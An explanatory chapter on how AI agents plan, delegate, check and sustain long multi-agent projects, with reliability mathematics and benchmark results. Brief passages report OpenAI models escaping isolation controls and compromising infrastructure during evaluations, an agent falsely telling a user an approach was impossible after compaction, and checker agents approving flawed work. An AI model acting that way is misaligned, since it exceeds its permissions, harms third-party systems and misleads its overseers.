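# What AI systems need in order to delegate and run large projects

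## What running a large project requires of an AI system

Some AI systems now run whole projects. A person sets a goal, and the system plans the work, divides it among other AI systems, checks the results and combines them, over hours or days and with little human help. Most of the published experience comes from writing software and doing research on the web. The size of project a system can run depends on several separate abilities, and it may have some without the others. For example, a system that writes excellent code may still plan badly or approve faulty work.

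### Models, agents and harnesses

The system is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to reply to text with text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A thousand tokens make about 750 English words, and companies charge for their models by the token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at one time. The instructions, the conversation so far and the contents of any files have to fit inside it.

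A model by itself gives one reply and stops. A developer turns it into an agent by giving it tools and running it in a loop. A tool is software that the model can call by writing a request in a set format, for instance to search the web, open a file or run a test. The surrounding software carries out the request, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent in essentially this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead defines agents by what they do, which is to make plans, adapt over many uncertain steps and act on their environment with little or no human oversight. Its examples of such actions include creating files and delegating tasks to other agents. An agent that plans a project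 and hands out the parts is called a lead agent, or orchestrator, and the agents that receive the parts are called subagents.

The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffolding. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides it into eight functions. Planning, memory, tools and standing instructions determine what the agent can do. Two more functions restrict the agent. The sandbox sets technical limits on which files and networks it can reach, and the permissions determine what it may do within those limits without asking. The remaining two check the agent's output and keep it running through crashes and timeouts. The sandbox and permissions can fail separately, so an agent correctly confined to its project folder may still be able to delete everything in it.

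Developers compare systems on benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed set of tasks. Each score applies to a model in a particular harness, and changing the harness can change the score considerably. Gertler and colleagues note that on a benchmark of mobile-app programming, the model Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 tasks in one harness and six in another. Those counts are small, but a comparison on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, gives firmer evidence. With the same model throughout, a package of changes to the harness raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72.

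The first such harness to attract a wide audience was AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023. It ran GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, in a loop in which the model wrote its own next prompts. The user typed a goal, and the program listed tasks, ranked them, carried them out and added new ones. New Atlas, a technology magazine, described it as playing a project manager that delegates steps to other AIs. It quickly topped the trending list on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it rarely finished anything. It lost track of what it had already done, repeated the same subtask and built further work on its own mistakes. The harness was part of the trouble, as well as the model. The later GPT-4o solved 6.7% of the hard tasks in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published scientific results, when it ran under AutoGPT, and 21.5% in a harness made for the purpose.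 By mid-2025 Anthropic was offering a research feature in which a lead agent directed several subagents at once. Even so, in February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) said most experts agreed that AI could not carry out multi-day projects independently. That judgment was out of date before the year ended. In March, in *The Code Agent Orchestra*, Osmani (2026) told an audience of programmers that in six months they had gone from working with one AI assistant to managing a team of agents. One group at OpenAI built a product of about a million lines of code without writing any by hand, and by the autumn single projects were running hundreds or thousands of agents.

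### How delegation differs from using a tool

A lead agent often starts a subagent through an ordinary tool call, so delegating a task and using a tool can look alike in the logs, but a subagent has to interpret what it receives. Suppose a company wants to translate a 200-file program from the programming language Python into another language, Rust. A tool that counts the lines in a file has nothing to interpret, while a subagent translating that file has choices to make on nearly every line. For example, Python programs usually signal a failure by raising an exception, which interrupts the work until another part of the program deals with it, whereas Rust functions usually return a value that marks the failure. The subagent has to decide how to turn one into the other, and whether to copy or correct a bug that it finds in the original. Several answers may be reasonable, but problems arise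 when two subagents choose different ones for files that have to work together.

The sender of a task has to specify the work beforehand and judge it afterwards. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes delegation from calling a subroutine because the sender passes on authority and responsibility along with the task. The sender therefore has to match the task to the receiver's abilities, say where the authority ends and monitor progress. The receiver's freedom can range from carrying out a strict specification to taking on an open-ended assignment that it may split up and delegate again.

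Tomašev and colleagues also warn of a hazard known from aviation and medicine, where large gaps in seniority lead to errors. A more capable sender may overestimate the receiver's knowledge or skill and ask for too much with too little explanation. The receiver, trained to follow instructions, may then carry out a poor request without objecting. A small misunderstanding at the top of a chain of agents can therefore pass all the way down.

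### The working cycle

Running a large project involves eight steps: goal, plan, split, brief, execute, check, combine and replan. In practice the steps overlap, and a system repeats them many times before it finishes.

The owner states the goal in a sentence or two, which leaves many questions open. For example, when the project is to replace an old program, the owner may not say whether the new one must reproduce bugs that customers rely on, or whether it may use different libraries. The lead agent needs to infer what the owner would want and notice which questions only the owner can settle. If it guesses wrong, the project will fail even if every later step succeeds.

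The plan sets the order of work and the decisions that all 200 files share, such as how to represent errors, dates and sums of money. It should also leave some details out. In a later account of a system that builds whole applications, Anthropic describes a planning agent told to set out the product and its general design but few technical details, because a wrong detail would carry through into everything built on it. When the planner was removed, the coding agent started work without a specification and produced an application with fewer features. The plan also has to be saved outside the context window. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system saves its plan to a separate memory because the harness cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. The original program alone would take up 600,000 tokens if the 200 files average 300 lines, at perhaps ten tokens a line.

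To split the work, the lead agent must know which files depend on which. If sixty files use the one that handles dates, the date file must be done first, and then the sixty can be done in parallel. If the lead agent doesn't know this, other agents wait for one another or build on files that are about to change. Anthropic judged in 2025 that most coding has fewer truly parallel tasks than research because of dependencies like these. Tomašev and colleagues' rule is to keep splitting the work until the delegator has a precise way to verify the result of each part. A group of files with its own tests meets this condition, but any file without tests needs some before anyone delegates it.

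Each subagent then needs a brief. Its context window contains none of the discussion that led to the plan, so the lead agent has to work out what information the subagent lacks. Anthropic found that a brief must contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Its early lead agents wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In the translation, subagents whose brief omits the rule for errors will produce files that do not fit together.

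Execution takes programming skill and the ability to recover from errors, since something will break over hundreds of tool calls. An agent that cannot recover may lose hours of work to a minor fault. Anthropic's engineers built their system to resume from the point of failure because starting again was expensive. They also found that telling an agent when a tool was failing and letting it adapt worked surprisingly well.

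A good way to check a translated file is to give the old and new versions the same inputs and compare the outputs. The checker still has to pick inputs that would expose a fault, and then report any fault it finds. Agents do neither reliably by default. Anthropic reports that they tend to praise their own mediocre work, and that even a separate checking agent at first identified real problems, decided they were unimportant and approved the work. The checking agent became strict enough only after several rounds of rewriting its instructions. If the checker misses a fault in the date file, that fault will affect sixty other files.

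A program may not work even if each of its two hundred files passes its own tests. In one of Anthropic's trials, a single agent built an application for designing video games. The characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls because of a fault in the code that connected them to the running game, and nothing on the screen showed where the fault was. Combining the parts requires tests of the whole program and an agent that can trace such a fault across files that different agents wrote.

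Halfway through, a subagent may report that a library the old program relies on has no counterpart in Rust. The owner may change the goal, an outside service may go down, or a subagent may stop responding. Tomašev and colleagues describe the response as a cycle of detecting the problem, diagnosing its cause and choosing a remedy. The lead agent might improve the brief, give the part to another agent or revise the plan, but it has to consider that switching may waste finished work. A system that replans badly keeps following a plan that no longer fits, or repeats the same steps without making progress, as AutoGPT did.

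### Three senses of "capability threshold"

Researchers and companies often describe how good a system has to be at all this in terms of "capability thresholds", which are levels of ability at which something changes, but they use the phrase for different things.

Being able to do a task can mean succeeding at it often enough to be useful. How often that is depends on the consequences of failure. A 50% success rate may be plenty when a test exposes failures within a minute, but nobody would accept it for a payroll program. The required success rate greatly affects which tasks count as within reach. Bengio and colleagues reported that the best systems then available succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person just over two hours (the systems' "time horizon"), but reached 80% only on tasks that take 25 minutes. Later models have far exceeded both figures.

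This threshold is steep in large projects, where a modest gain in the reliability of either the coding or the checking can turn a project that would probably fail into one that would probably work. Suppose each of the 200 translated files independently has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. If checking catches and repairs 90% of faults, each file's chance rises to 99.9% and the whole program's to about 82%. These figures are only a guide, because real faults are not independent. Agents that work from the same mistaken brief will make the same mistake.

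A second meaning is the level at which delegating beats doing the work oneself. The lead agent has to write the brief, the subagent has to learn the material, and one of them or a third agent has to check the result. Tomašev and colleagues call this total the delegation overhead and use it to derive a "complexity floor", below which an agent should do short, predictable, low-stakes tasks itself. A 20-line file probably falls below the floor, since the brief could easily be longer than the file. In Anthropic's 2025 data, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, so a team's results had to justify nearly four times the expense of one agent. They can do so when the single agent fails outright. One agent spent 20 minutes and $9 on the broken game application, while a planner, a builder and a checker together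 spent six hours and $200 on a version in which the game could be played. Each setup was tried only once, and the advantage of a team changes as models improve. Anthropic found that with Claude Opus 4.5, the separate checker caught important faults throughout a build. With its successor, Opus 4.6, the coding agent handled many of the same tasks reliably alone, and the checker became an unnecessary expense for those tasks.

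Company safety policies use "threshold" differently, to mean a level of ability at which the company must add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe these policies as typically consisting of if-then commitments, which specify what a developer will do when its systems reach predefined levels. These levels concern the harm an ability could do, so they need not match the point at which a system becomes useful or cheap to delegate to. A system might translate the 200 files well and cheaply and remain below every such level. Another might cross one through an ability that works only occasionally, if a single success could do serious damage.

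The harness also complicates these measurements. Gertler and colleagues report that during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past their isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and some third-party systems. OpenAI then built a new test of how readily its models attack systems outside their assigned task. In preliminary runs, the rate of such attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the company replaced its research set-up with the harness and instructions it uses in its products. The test measures a tendency rather than an ability, but a company that sets a threshold for either has to state which harness the model ran in.

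## Keeping a long task on course

The arithmetic that gave the 200-file translation only a 13% chance of being right also applies to a single agent's work. Over a day, an agent may open hundreds of files, run hundreds of commands and make thousands of small choices, so it can fail at a long task even if no step is hard.

### How small errors add up

Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and nobody repairs an error. Then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.999, an agent gets through 100 steps about 90% of the time, 1,000 steps about 37% of the time and 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time. Setting pⁿ equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for n gives the longest run that the agent can complete at that rate:

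n = ln(s) / ln(p)

If an agent has a 99.9% chance of completing each step correctly, and the steps succeed independently, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 693 steps without error. For a 99% chance, the task can be only about ten steps long.

Small improvements in accuracy per step therefore matter a great deal. If an agent errs once in 10,000 steps instead of once in 1,000, its score on a test of single steps rises only from 99.9% to 99.99%, but its 50% length rises from 693 steps to about 6,900. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues from this that tests made of short questions make progress look slower than it is. The paper treats the formula as a simplification, because real models are not equally accurate at every step and sometimes correct their own mistakes.

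### A constant rate of failure

Real work seldom divides into countable steps, so Toby Ord of the University of Oxford measured tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of that time. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive material, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

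The model also predicts how lengths at different success rates compare. The 80% length should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% length, the 90% length about a seventh, and the 99% length about a seventieth. Ord compared this with results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on 170 tasks in programming, cybersecurity and related work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, had a 50% length of 59 minutes and an 80% length of 15 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which is within the margin of error of the predicted third. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part means failing the task, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and over 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours, far more often than the model predicts for tasks that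 long.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant failure rate and accepted a reanalysis that uses a more flexible curve. On this curve, the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/b)ᶜ), where b sets the scale and c sets the shape. The failure rate is constant if c is 1, falls as the task goes on if c is below 1, and rises if c is above 1. The estimates of c were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. This makes success on very long tasks more likely than the constant rate implied, but high reliability on short ones harder to reach. At c = 0.6, the task length that an agent completes 99% of the time is less than a thousandth of the length it completes 50% of the time. Another curve fits the same data about as well and gives a 99% length twenty times longer, so Ord calls such figures "deeply uncertain".

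A curve can fall even when an agent becomes no safer as it works through a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half a 20% chance. Across all tasks, the failure rate is 10.5% at the first step. By the eleventh it is only 3%, even though the rate within each task stays the same, because nearly all the runs still going are on the easy tasks. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem affects METR's curves generally. Whenever the 80% length is at most a quarter of the 50% length, either a constant or a rising failure rate within each task could have produced the curve. That condition holds for 19 of the 20 models Zhao analysed in METR's newer data.

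Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much of the variation comes from the tasks themselves. Zhao found no evidence in them of a falling rate, and for several of the strongest models they suggested a rising one. But this reading assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as the same work set as a short task. Zhao's own experiment, which used puzzles rather than agent work, shows that a longer task can make even the early steps harder. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had to work through a chain of simple sums using numbers from lists in the prompt. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to 48 steps. Most of the drop came from the longer lists, which added just 144 tokens. A second model showed the same effect, and the lists accounted for about half of it.

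### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they execute good plans badly. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, any mistake was one of execution.

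All but the smallest models took the first step almost perfectly. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. The models had almost no trouble looking up numbers or adding them separately, but they struggled to keep the total correct while doing both.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. The growing length of the text or the model's own mistakes in it could explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the whole record was correct, the largest models stayed almost perfect, so length alone did them little harm. As the share of wrong answers increased, their accuracy fell. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning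 and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a record full of errors is likely to continue with errors.

Larger models showed the effect too, but models trained to reason before answering did not. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing all but the most recent turns helped the other models, but this is possible only when those turns contain everything needed for the next step. Asking a model to recheck its earlier answers gave mixed results, because the rechecking filled the context window and introduced new mistakes.

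Leading models now reason by default, so the effect in its pure form matters less than it used to, but something similar may still happen in agent work. The researchers read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, followed this pattern. One agent, for example, kept rewording a failed search and paging through irrelevant results. The researchers acknowledge that such judgments are subjective, and the failures date from 2025 or earlier.

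### What repair changes

All the figures for pⁿ hold only if one error ruins the task. As in the translation example, repairing 90% of errors as they occur cuts the rate of remaining errors tenfold. At p = 0.999, the chance of completing 1,000 steps then rises from 37% to about 90%.

An agent can also repair its work by returning to a saved point. Suppose it takes all 1,000 steps, runs a test that always detects failure, and starts over if the test fails. It will need 2.7 attempts on average, or about 2,700 steps. If it tests and saves its work every 100 steps and repeats only the blocks that fail, it will need about 1,105 steps on average. With perfect tests the agent always finishes eventually, so a longer task takes more steps but is no less likely to succeed. Real tests miss some faults, which the agent then saves along with the good work.

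Zhao's experiment suggests that saved points can also reduce errors. When the model received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate dropped back to that of a short task. The method depends on knowing that the starting value is correct.

### Accepting a step by vote

When there is no test for a step, a system can ask for the same step several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, the chance of accepting the right one is

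pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of getting n steps right is this number to the power n. At p = 0.999, a lead of two votes lets through about one wrong step in a million. The chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 99.9%, but a million steps would still succeed only about 37% of the time. A lead of three lets through one wrong step in a billion, which brings the million-step task to 99.9% as well. It costs little more than three answers per step, because the answers nearly always agree. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

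The researchers tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier reasoning models, working alone, had rarely got beyond five or six disks. The system used a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, with a lead of three. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were a sign of confusion, with the error rate rising from about one in a thousand to about one in ten once an answer passed 700 tokens. The system made every move correctly.

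The researchers acknowledge that a short ordinary program can solve the same puzzle. They chose the puzzle to test reliability over many steps, and it suits voting better than most projects do.

Voting helps only where the right answer is the most common one. If a model makes the same mistake 60% of the time at some step, requiring a lead of three votes will select that mistake 77% of the time. The formula also assumes errors are independent, and they were not entirely independent even in this uniform puzzle, where one step took 18 rounds to settle for no apparent reason. Agents working from the same faulty brief would agree on the wrong answer.

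The steps also have to be small enough for two correct answers to match. Correct translations of a file, unlike correct moves of a disk, are almost never identical, so a system would need some other way to recognise that they agree. Somebody has to know what the steps are, too. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into moves, whereas a lead agent discovers much of the work as it goes. Meyerson's team has begun to let agents vote on how to divide a problem, with promising but preliminary results on multiplying long numbers. On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from taking a majority vote at each turn.

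### Working past the context window

A long task produces more text than the context window can hold. Most harnesses handle this with compaction, in which the model writes a summary of its work so far, the harness discards the full history, and the model continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that compacting before the window is full can also help, because models use very long inputs less well.

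The instructions for the summary resemble those for a shift handover. In *RECAP* (2026), a study of training agents to work with compaction, the prompt asks for progress and key decisions, constraints, remaining steps and any data needed to continue. The harness then keeps only the original task, the summary and the agent's latest action with its result.

No summary is guaranteed to keep what the agent will need. As *KVMem* (2026) argues, a summary is shorter than the history, so two different histories can lead to the same summary. If a later question depends on the difference between them, the agent cannot answer it from the summary. Each further compaction summarises an earlier summary and loses more (*You don't need long context*, 2026). The agent may not notice, because it cannot detect an error in a summary (*Beyond Compaction*, 2026) from the summary alone.

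How much compaction harms the work depends on what else the agent can consult. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested several leading models of early 2026 on tasks such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch. The tests forced compaction at anywhere from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, but the agents' code and results stayed on disk, and the agents could reread them after each summary. The compaction point made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token context windows. The older GPT-5.3-Codex dropped from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the research papers when compaction came earliest.

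Summaries preserved the rules of the task less reliably. Agents rebuilding a program had three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real users working with agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can therefore produce good code while breaking a rule that is no longer in its context. Keeping the original task in the context, as the *RECAP* harness does, would preserve rules given at the start, but not those the user adds later.

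An agent can also lose track of a decision when its context is compacted. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a session in which an agent had found a way to do exactly what the user asked but had not started building it. After a compaction, it built a workaround instead and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction. Without compaction, the agent stuck to its decision in all 15 runs. They then tested three compaction methods, with 35 runs each. Their own method keeps every user message and everything the agent wrote to the user, word for word, and provides a tool for searching the rest. The agent stuck to its decision about twice as often with this method as with an ordinary summary. The evidence comes from a single session, and the researchers were testing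 their own method, although a second model showed the same pattern.

Saving the history is not enough. Salle and colleagues wrote the full history to a file and told the agent where it was. The two models with large context windows scored about the same as before on the research papers, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. In Woolford and Suzuki's experiment, the agent did better than it did with a summary, even when the search tool could not retrieve its earlier reasoning, so the text that stayed visible to the agent seems to have strongly influenced its decision.

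### Notes, handovers and day-long harnesses

Developers who run agents for days try to depend less on summaries. In *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), notes from an event in November, the software developer Clement Pang describes Intent, an open-source system for directing many agents. Intent keeps the specification outside any agent's context window, in a shared space where agents can search and edit it as they work. Notes stored this way survive any number of compactions, but they contain only what an agent wrote down. A note about which approach to use may omit why the agent rejected the alternatives.

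Intent also lets an agent hand its work to a new agent before its context window fills. The two exchange what they know, and then the old one stops. The new agent can question the old one while the full history still exists, which it couldn't do with only a summary. The handoff still loses anything neither agent mentions, and Pang reported no measurements. Models also often stop early by treating the work as complete, so Intent notifies them when a finished task has made new ones possible.

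Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OneDayAgent*, measured the effects of a harness's parts on 104 everyday assignments, such as researching a subject and producing a report. Their harness splits a request into at most six parts and passes only the answers and files from one part to the next. It summarises older work when the context window is 90% full, and at the end it compares the result with the original request and repairs what is missing. Without the memory functions, the agent overflowed its window or lost track of its work and could not finish tasks. With memory but no splitting or final check, the harness scored 0.771 out of 1, as graded by another model. Adding splitting and the final check raised the score to 0.821 but nearly doubled the average time, from 28 minutes to 54. Adding the final check alone raised the score to 0.804 and took only two more minutes.

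## Splitting a project and deciding what to hand over

Splitting a task keeps each agent's context small and lets several agents work at once. The time saved depends on how many parts have to wait for others. Whether the saving is worth the money depends on what it costs to explain each part and check the result. A lead agent has to estimate all of this before it hands anything over.

### Dependency graphs and the critical path

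A lead agent can represent a project as a graph, with a point for each part and an arrow from each part to every part that needs its result. The arrows must not form a loop, because each part in the loop would need another to be finished first, and none could be started. Some files in real programs depend on each other, and the lead agent can give these to a single subagent or decide beforehand how they will exchange data.

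Suppose each of the 200 files in the translation takes an agent half an hour, or 100 hours in total. Suppose also that the longest chain of dependencies contains five files, each of which needs the one before it. This chain, called the critical path, takes two and a half hours however many agents the project has. Ten agents need at least ten hours to finish the project. Forty might finish in two and a half hours, but adding more agents cannot make the project any faster.

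In general, with W hours of work, a critical path of L hours and N agents,

max(W/N, L) ≤ shortest possible time ≤ W/N + L

A schedule never exceeds the upper limit if no agent sits idle while a part is ready to start. Only a delay on the critical path is certain to delay the whole project, so the lead agent should start the files on that path first. It can also shorten the path by deciding in advance which functions the date file will offer, so that agents can begin on the sixty files that use them before the date file exists. They will have to redo some of that work if the decision is wrong.

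Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, expresses a similar limit in terms of shares. If a share s of the work must happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among N agents, the project runs faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Under Amdahl's law, when 10% of the work is sequential, ten agents are 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred are 9.2 times as fast and a thousand are 9.9 times as fast. The speedup stays below ten times however many agents are added. In an agent project, the sequential share includes writing the plan, combining the parts and waiting for the owner to answer questions. Real gains are smaller than these figures because the law doesn't include the work of coordination.

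*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, adapts the critical path to agents. It divides a run into stages, in each of which the lead agent either acts itself or starts a group of subagents in parallel, and counts

critical steps = sum over all stages of (lead agent's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose the lead agent takes one step to start ten subagents, and each subagent takes 20 steps. The stage counts as 21 steps, although the agents took 201 in total. If one subagent needs 80 steps, the stage counts as 81. Adding subagents lowers the count only when it shortens the longest job.

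### A break-even rule for delegation

A part can be ready to start and still not be worth handing over. Let b be the cost of writing the brief, w the cost of the subagent's work, c the cost of checking it, r the cost of repairing a bad result, and d the cost to the lead agent of doing the part itself. If q is the chance that the subagent's work is acceptable, delegation is cheaper on average when

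b + w + c + (1 − q)r < d

which is the same as

q > 1 − (d − b − w − c)/r

If the brief costs 8, the work 10, checking 12 and repair 60, delegating a part has an expected cost of 30 + 60(1 − q), where q is the probability that the work needs no repair. If doing the part directly costs 60, delegation costs less only when q is above 0.5. Even if the subagent's work were free, q would have to exceed 0.33, because the brief and the checking would still cost 20.

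The rule also gives a value for the "complexity floor" that Tomašev and colleagues describe. With the same overheads, any part that the lead agent could do itself for 30 or less is not worth delegating, even to a subagent that never fails.

All this assumes that checking catches every fault. Suppose it catches only 90% of bad results, and each one it misses takes an effort of 600 to fix later, as a fault in the date file might once sixty other files rely on it. A bad result then takes an average effort of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 600, or 114, and q has to exceed 0.74. The rule also assumes that the lead agent's own work has no faults, and it gives no value to speed or to space in the context window. A lead agent that is short of either may have good reason to delegate even when q is below the threshold.

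### Deciding when to delegate

The lead agent has to guess q and the costs from the task. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models make the resulting decision, using 166 office tasks from eight areas, including course management, online retail and academic research. One task was to survey research papers and present the findings in slides. For each task, they wrote an ideal plan that specified which subagents should run, when, and on what. According to these plans, 89 tasks call for delegation, and the lead agent is efficient enough alone on the other 77.

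The plans show that reading is much easier to divide among subagents than writing. Tasks that needed subagents only to gather information needed 8.6 on average, all at once, while tasks that needed them only to write or edit needed 2.3. Tasks that needed both usually took two rounds, because the writing couldn't start until the information had been gathered.

Three scores measure how closely a model follows the plans. The under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 tasks on which the lead agent delegated nothing, and the over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 on which it delegated something. The hit score is high only if most of the parts the agent delegated were in the ideal plan and it delegated most of the parts in that plan.

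Ding and colleagues first varied the set-up with one cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. With a general planner, explorer and coder to call on, it under-delegated on 52.8% of tasks and over-delegated on 9.0%, with a hit score of 27.1%. Replacing the explorer and coder with six specialists, such as a financial-market analyst and an office-report builder, cut under-delegation to 16.8% and raised the hit score to 47.4%, but over-delegation rose to 57.1%. Forcing the model to consult the planner first had a similar effect. The specialists made the model more willing to delegate, but no better at telling which tasks called for it. The gap between how often it delegated on tasks that called for it and on tasks that did not fell from 38 percentage points with general subagents to 26 with specialists.

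They then gave the same model the ideal plans, which it followed almost perfectly, with a hit score of 92.5%. On the tasks where it delegated, it succeeded about as often as a single agent. Its normalised scores imply that it took about 13% fewer critical steps on the tasks it solved, at 3.2 times the cost. The plans were designed for parallel work and an uncluttered context, not for low cost, so a task that "calls for delegation" in this test may still fail the break-even rule. Only this model received the ideal plans, and a stronger one might benefit more from them.

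The main comparison tested each of eight models with the specialist subagents against the same model working alone. The cost column covers only solved tasks in which the model delegated, and is again calculated from the normalised scores.

| Model | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Hit score | Change in success rate, all tasks (points) | Cost compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
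| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 51.1% | +4.2 | 1.5× |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 47.6% | +10.2 | 1.6× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 16.8% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 0.0 | 2.0× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 41.0% | −21.7 | 2.6× |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 37.0% | +1.2 | 2.1× |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 34.1% | +10.2 | 1.0× |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31.4% | −4.2 | 1.9× |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 15.5% | +3.6 | 1.7× |

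GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 92% of the tasks that called for it and 94% of those that did not, so its decision to delegate barely depended on the task. When it could delegate, it failed 45 tasks that it had solved alone and solved only nine that it had failed alone. Ding and colleagues attribute 33 of the 45 failures to bad results that passed from one agent to the next. In one, a subagent analysing teaching workloads returned an incomplete summary after a few steps. The subagents writing the spreadsheet and the emails relied on that summary, and the task failed after 41 critical steps, whereas a single agent had solved it in 21.

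Other runs illustrate the break-even rule. For a literature review, DeepSeek's model correctly sent out five research subagents in parallel, but it then started a sixth to write the report. The sixth took 70 steps, bringing the whole run to 97 critical steps, compared with 51 for a single agent. Delegation helped Kimi K3 with a task that was too long for one agent. Alone, the model reached the 100-step limit without delivering anything, but with subagents reading course pages in parallel, it finished in 67.

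Delegation explains only part of the changes in success rate. Ding and colleagues trace the difference in 559 of the 1,328 paired runs to the lead agent doing better or worse than the single agent while working alone. Its instructions differed because they included advice on delegating, and ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for some of the rest. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gained seven tasks and lost seven when its lead agent worked alone. Kimi K3 newly solved 26 tasks, half of them without delegating. Qwen3.8-Max gained most clearly from delegation, with 14 of its 20 new successes traced to subagents and only three tasks lost.

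Ding and colleagues rank the models by multiplying the hit score by an average of success, speed and cost, so a high rank partly reflects agreement with the plans. GLM-5.3 ranks first, and Kimi K3 ranks only fourth, although it was the only model to beat the single agent on success, speed and cost.

The conditions may also have favoured some models. All of them ran in a version of Kimi Code, a harness from the company that makes Kimi K3. Each used its default reasoning level, which was medium for GPT-5.6 Sol and the maximum for Kimi K3 and both GLM models. The test did not include any Gemini model or the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also covered only a lead agent with subagents; the controlled comparisons of agent teams cover other structures.

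### Choosing whom to delegate to

The subagents in *MS-Eval* all ran on the same model as the lead agent. When several models are available, the lead agent also has to choose among them. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice with eleven models from seven companies. Each took a turn as lead agent on 425 tasks that involved answering questions with tools, handling customer requests and calling software functions. The lead agent could pass any part of a task to another model by name. The researchers had already measured each model on seven skills, using separate tasks, so they could tell whether the lead agent passed work to the model that had done best on the skill it required.

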